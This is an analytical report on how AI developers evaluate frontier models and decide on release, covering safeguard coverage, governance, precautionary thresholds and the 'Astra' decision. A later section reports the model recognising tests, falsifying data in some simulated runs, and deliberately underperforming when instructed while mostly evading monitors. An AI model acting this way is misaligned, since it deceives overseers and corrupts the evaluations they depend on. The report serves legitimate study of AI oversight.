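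Mowshowitz sensibly concludes that someone who claims to have got past a classifier may well have used a route it doesn't cover. Developers could help by publishing where each safeguard applies. OpenAI does this for the separate system that monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour, disclosing that the system doesn't cover one of OpenAI's APIs.

### Models that anyone can download

Most safeguards run on the developer's computers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, gets a copy without the developer's classifiers, account checks or monitoring. Tests of those safeguards therefore apply only to the developer's own service.

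An open model's refusals come with its weights, but they may not last. The Frontier Model Forum warns that safety training changes how a model behaves without removing what it can do, and that further training can undo it. If an open model refuses 98% of harmful requests, that rate may not hold once a user modifies the model. Davies found open models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

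Since a developer can't update copies that people have already downloaded, a jailbreak for an open model keeps working on every old copy.

Developers of open models can try to prevent them from gaining dangerous abilities, for example by removing certain biological texts from the training data. But the Forum notes that vaccine researchers need much of the same knowledge, and that a model may infer the missing information from harmless material. Removing knowledge after training is even less reliable, because people may be able to restore it with modest effort. To test either approach, evaluators would have to retrain the model as an attacker might, then measure what it can do.

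Protections outside the model, such as DNA manufacturers refusing dangerous orders, work equally well whether the customer used an open or a closed model. However, the Forum points out that the law doesn't require manufacturers to screen orders, and some don't.

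## How do test results become decisions?

Test scores, red-teaming findings and trial results go to a small group inside the company, who decide what the evidence shows. No single test is decisive. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model's rating reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how reliable each test is.

OpenAI starts with automated tests. For each one it sets an indicative threshold in advance, a score at which the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. Staff compile the results for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a capability threshold, or ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group examines a second report,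 on safeguards, and recommends release, further testing or different conditions.

OpenAI doesn't say how many indicative thresholds a model has to exceed, and the number strongly affects the chance of a false alarm. If a harmless model had a 20% chance of exceeding each of four thresholds, and the results were independent, it would exceed at least one of them 59% of the time, but three or more less than 3% of the time. GPT-6 Astra exceeded three out of four in biology, and OpenAI rated it "high". A committee that decides after seeing the scores can discount a faulty test, unlike a fixed rule, but outsiders can't tell whether exceeding two of the four would have led to the same rating.

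### Who decides, and who can overrule them?

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. Sam Altman, the chief executive, left that committee in 2024, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, though OpenAI may withhold highly sensitive details.

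When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy left the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance with the policy. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects directors and whose members have no financial stake in the company. Williams and Freund explain that under version 3 of the policy, the board and the trust must approve a Risk Report if the decision to go ahead relies partly on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what rivals' models already pose.

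Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. It didn't request one for the August report, and Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it should at least do so next time. Separately, an outside party checks every year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. That check could reveal that a report is missing, but it isn't designed to test whether a report's conclusions are right.

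Google DeepMind's framework gives less detail, leaving approval to "appropriate" corporate governance bodies. The February 2025 version listed the company's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council as examples. Outsiders therefore can't determine from the framework alone which body decided about a particular model.

Governments rarely take part in these decisions. The American export controls that led Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026 came after the models' release. When OpenAI delayed Astra, a White House official said the company had informed the administration voluntarily (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

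### From "shown to be dangerous" to "cannot be ruled out"

Anthropic's old policy grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, required stronger protection for model weights, as well as measures to stop a model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic first applied it in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, although it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need it. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that the company could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic technical training to develop such weapons.

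The evidence was mixed. In trials of written planning, people who used Opus 4 scored much higher and made fewer critical mistakes than people who had only the internet. But a 2024 laboratory pilot with eight participants showed no sign that an earlier version of Claude helped. All the participants, with or without Claude, did surprisingly well at the basic tasks, which Anthropic took as a hint that practical skill might be less of an obstacle than many experts believe. The pilot was too small to confirm or rule out the danger.

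OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. It had announced in June 2025 that its models were approaching the "high" level in biology. In July it gave that rating to ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate software, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

The argument for taking precautions when test results leave doubt is that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards does much more harm than adding safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose that adding safeguards does 1 unit of harm and releasing a dangerous model without them does 50. The safeguards are then worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 2%, and few tests can push the chance that low. If the only precaution available were a halt in development that did 20 units of harm, the chance would have to exceed 40%.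 Companies should therefore be much readier to add classifiers than to halt development.

Anthropic's treatment of its two biological thresholds fits this pattern. By August 2026 it was acting as though several of its models had crossed the threshold for known weapons. But in June it judged that Mythos 5 hadn't crossed the threshold for novel weapons, while calling this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

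Anthropic changed the threshold for novel weapons to its current wording about rare specialists two weeks before it released Mythos 5. Without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift" well-resourced attackers, so it might well have met the old threshold, which required only significant help. The new wording may describe the danger better, as Anthropic argues, but the timing makes it hard to tell how much the conclusion depended on the evidence rather than on the change in the threshold.

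Precautionary ratings also tend to last. OpenAI still called its biology rating precautionary when it released Astra, more than a year after the first such rating, and it accepts that further laboratory studies could change its assessment. To lower the rating, it would need good evidence that current models don't help novices much, but the only large laboratory trial used models from mid-2025.

### The Astra decision

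In August 2026 OpenAI applied the same reasoning to its highest cyber threshold, "critical", where its framework requires much more than classifiers. If a model reaches that threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What its framework called for |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra; paused work on the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements | Extra safeguards during development for a model that has reached "critical" or is forecast to |
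| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training and a continuing hold on its largest planned run; said it would revise the framework | A halt at "critical" until OpenAI had specified safeguards; OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model got that far |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run under new safety and security requirements | The same |
| 1 September | Rated Astra "critical" and judged its safeguards sufficient for release | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, both during development and before release |
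| 3 September | Released Astra, with the most advanced cyber abilities reserved at first for a small group of testers | Publication of the tests, the safeguards and the reasons for the decision |

The first step closely followed the framework. OpenAI reached its conclusion on the evening of 6 August, after a few days of test results, and published it the next day without waiting to be certain.

The extra monitoring that followed adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use when they run, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

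The framework deserves less credit for the pauses in training. The two-week pause affected reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. It followed the Hugging Face intrusion, in which Astra played no part. OpenAI gave both the intrusion and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down, but didn't say how much each contributed. On 18 August, it disclosed that the large run, for future versions of Astra, was already on hold. Without the intrusion, the company might have slowed down less.

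OpenAI also never completely halted Astra's development, but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It can reply that the halt applies to models that have reached "critical", and that it hadn't yet decided that Astra had. When it decided this on 1 September, it considered the safeguards sufficient, and it had restarted the large run four days earlier.

OpenAI may have avoided a halt by delaying the rating until its safeguards were ready, as any company could. The prospect of a halt may instead have made OpenAI strengthen its safeguards early, in which case the framework worked well. The published record is consistent with both interpretations. To choose between them, outsiders would need to know when the Safety Advisory Group first thought that Astra had probably crossed the threshold.

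The standard the safeguards had to meet is also unclear. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI had promised "stronger requirements" for what counts as sufficiently minimising a risk. Its September announcement described two dangers, malicious users and a model that acts without authorisation, and listed protections against each, but didn't state how much protection a "critical" model needs. A year earlier, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had criticised the policy for the same omission.

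OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became "critical", but it still hadn't done so when it released Astra. Most of the framework dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI had made no binding promise to update it sooner, but the delay meant that the company first applied its most demanding rule while planning to replace the framework that contained it.

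Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported two days before the release that the small group of testers would get the advanced cyber abilities first, followed by members of Daybreak Blue. OpenAI had commercial reasons not to wait much longer. According to Fortune (2026), it regards sales of its models for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue. A staged release let it begin serving those customers while keeping the most dangerous abilities from the public.

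### What weakens the evidence?

When tests are saturated, developers rely more on judgement to make decisions. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that a model had reached one of its thresholds for automated AI research, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In August it said it was less confident than before in its assessment of Model 2, an unreleased model that its staff use heavily for coding and other work, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities" (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*).

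These statements are about AI research, but the problem extends beyond it. *Section 2* notes that Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic risks from Claude Mythos Preview remained low involved judgement calls, because the model had saturated many of the concrete tests. The people making those calls work for a company that wants to release the model. They may still judge fairly, but their opinions are much harder for outsiders to check than test scores.

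Models that recognise when they are being tested create a different problem, mainly for evidence about how they will behave. That evidence matters to decisions about cyber risk because OpenAI has to protect against a "critical" model acting on its own as well as against malicious users.

OpenAI had Astra attempt 54,218 tasks taken from its employees' past work. In 9.6% of them, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness that it might be in a test, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. Astra also received 53% fewer flags for severe misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. It still received about 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, so the suspicions the models wrote down don't explain Astra's better behaviour. Astra may still have behaved better because of suspicions it didn't write down, and it tends to write down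 less of its reasoning than its predecessor.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, saw signs of test awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. In one of Apollo's simulations, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about the model in either direction, because Astra so often recognised the tests and Apollo had so little time.

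Deliberate underperformance can make capability test results unreliable. Besides its experiment with the WMDP questions, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a programming test and avoid detection. A monitor that read Astra's reasoning caught none of the cases. The first layer of the monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice, which also had access to Astra's actions, caught 2.1%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) listed this weakness among the most important facts about the launch.

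Under OpenAI's framework, if a model is able and inclined to underperform, the company should either find a way to draw out its full ability or assume a conservative upper limit. Astra can underperform, but OpenAI saw it do so only when instructed, so the rule may not apply. Counting refusals as correct answers, as OpenAI does in its biology tests, doesn't adjust for answers that a model gets wrong on purpose.

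Underperformance can undermine only the conclusion that a model is below a threshold. In cyber, Astra already has the highest rating, so hidden ability couldn't raise it. In biology, OpenAI concluded that Astra was below "critical", which depends on the model having tried. Astra scored 0.53 on the virus-shell test, below OpenAI's provisional threshold of 0.60. Nothing suggests that Astra held back on that test, but a 12% reduction would have been enough to lower a score of 0.60 to 0.53, and Astra cut its WMDP score by about 19% when instructed to underperform.

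OpenAI says there is a limit to how much further it will let its ability to monitor models decline, unless it finds new ways to show that the models are well aligned. It hasn't said what the limit is, so nobody outside the company will know when a model has reached it.

Short timetables make all of these problems worse. Apollo had three days with Astra, but only two days of fast access to a version whose reasoning it could read. The UK's AI Security Institute couldn't finish testing how easily people could monitor Astra when it acted as an agent. OpenAI released the model 27 days after announcing that it might be "critical". That was long enough to strengthen safeguards and repeat automated tests, but far too short for a new laboratory trial.

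Anthropic had the same difficulty much earlier. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had completed one round of tests three days late because its staff were still improving their elicitation. Some tests had also lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. In response, the company extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. This gave its staff more time to test each model well, but it also meant that an improvement could go unmeasured for longer.

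Risk Reports can also fall behind. Anthropic published its latest one, which is 186 pages long according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), on 14 August 2026, but it covered events only up to 15 July. By 1 September, Anthropic had published a system card for another model, Mythos 5.1. The company partly makes up for the delay by using its system cards to discuss how a significantly more capable model would change the previous Risk Report.

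### What if rivals don't match the safeguards?

OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a "high" or "critical" model without comparable protection. OpenAI reasons that such a release would increase the danger to everyone and limit how much its own safeguards could reduce it. The company must first rigorously confirm that the release has happened. It may then adjust its safeguards only if it judges that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledges the change publicly, and remains more protective than the other developer.

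Remaining more protective than a careless rival is a weak condition. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99% of harmful requests and the rival's stopped 50%, OpenAI could reduce its own to 60% and still meet the condition. The main limit on weakening safeguards therefore has to be the judgement about overall risk. OpenAI could most easily argue that the risk hadn't changed if attackers could already get equally good help from the rival. But if several developers each made a small change that seemed harmless by itself, attackers could end up with many more models to get help from.

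OpenAI did not invoke this clause in any of its announcements about Astra. Its Safety Advisory Group still considers rivals, because the framework lists the risk from other companies' models as a factor in deciding whether safeguards are sufficient. That part of the framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce how much the comparison affected its decision.

Google DeepMind similarly warned in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

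Anthropic has steadily broadened the conditions under which it can loosen its restrictions. In 2023 it allowed itself to do so only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards a global catastrophe. From 2024 it could do so if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It promised that in that case it would make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act.

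Before version 3 of its policy, Anthropic promised strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals fell short. Under version 3, it promises more modest safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. It also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards when they are clearly more effective and cost about the same. This could improve standards if one company finds a cheap and effective protection, but it won't help with protections that are expensive for everyone.

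### Fixed commitments or reasoned reports?

The debate over Anthropic's new policy is partly about what a promise to pause was worth. Anthropic justifies the change by citing competition from less careful developers and the pressure that the old thresholds put on its staff. It has since clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks it should.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change but came to support it with reservations. They argue that Anthropic had three options if it couldn't meet its own requirements. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise on paper and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its reasoning. They prefer the last option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They also value the Risk Reports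 for covering models that only Anthropic's own staff use, and they note that the company kept all its existing safeguards.

Journalists and regulators would have noticed if Anthropic had broken a promise to pause, but Williams and Freund doubt that a report that found the risk unacceptable and still justified a release would provoke the same reaction. They also think a company that blames a collective action problem for its choices should push harder for regulation that would bind everyone.

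Critics such as Mowshowitz reply that people had relied on the old promise. If a company drops a commitment when it becomes hard to keep, people have little reason to trust the next one, and a reasoned report gives the company much more freedom. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, for example, has a section on the benefits of the company operating at the frontier. Those benefits may be real, but a company could justify almost any release by giving them enough weight.

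The August 2026 report provides some evidence for Anthropic's side. The company raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cyber tests. It also raised its earlier assessment of the risk from known biological weapons after discovering that its classifiers hadn't covered contractors. If the old thresholds had discouraged staff from reporting bad news, one would expect roughly this improvement after their removal.

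Disclosing a problem doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. The Next Web considered the gap in the classifiers the most serious disclosure in the report, but most coverage led with the misalignment rating. Axios reported that Anthropic wasn't slowing development broadly. The company had no plans to release Model 2, but it described the model as one of many experimental models it never intended to release, so the higher risk rating wasn't the reason.

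OpenAI still had a rule with a prescribed consequence, and that summer it held back training and delayed a release. This is the best recent evidence that fixed commitments can change what a company does, although the Hugging Face intrusion probably caused some of the delay. OpenAI also decided to revise its framework within two weeks of finding that a model might be "critical", which lends some support to Anthropic's complaint that such rules are hard to write years in advance.

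Some fixed commitments would avoid the problem of falling behind. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could promise minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or require the board's approval before releasing any model above a certain capability level. Anthropic could keep either promise whatever its competitors did, and outsiders could easily tell if it broke one.
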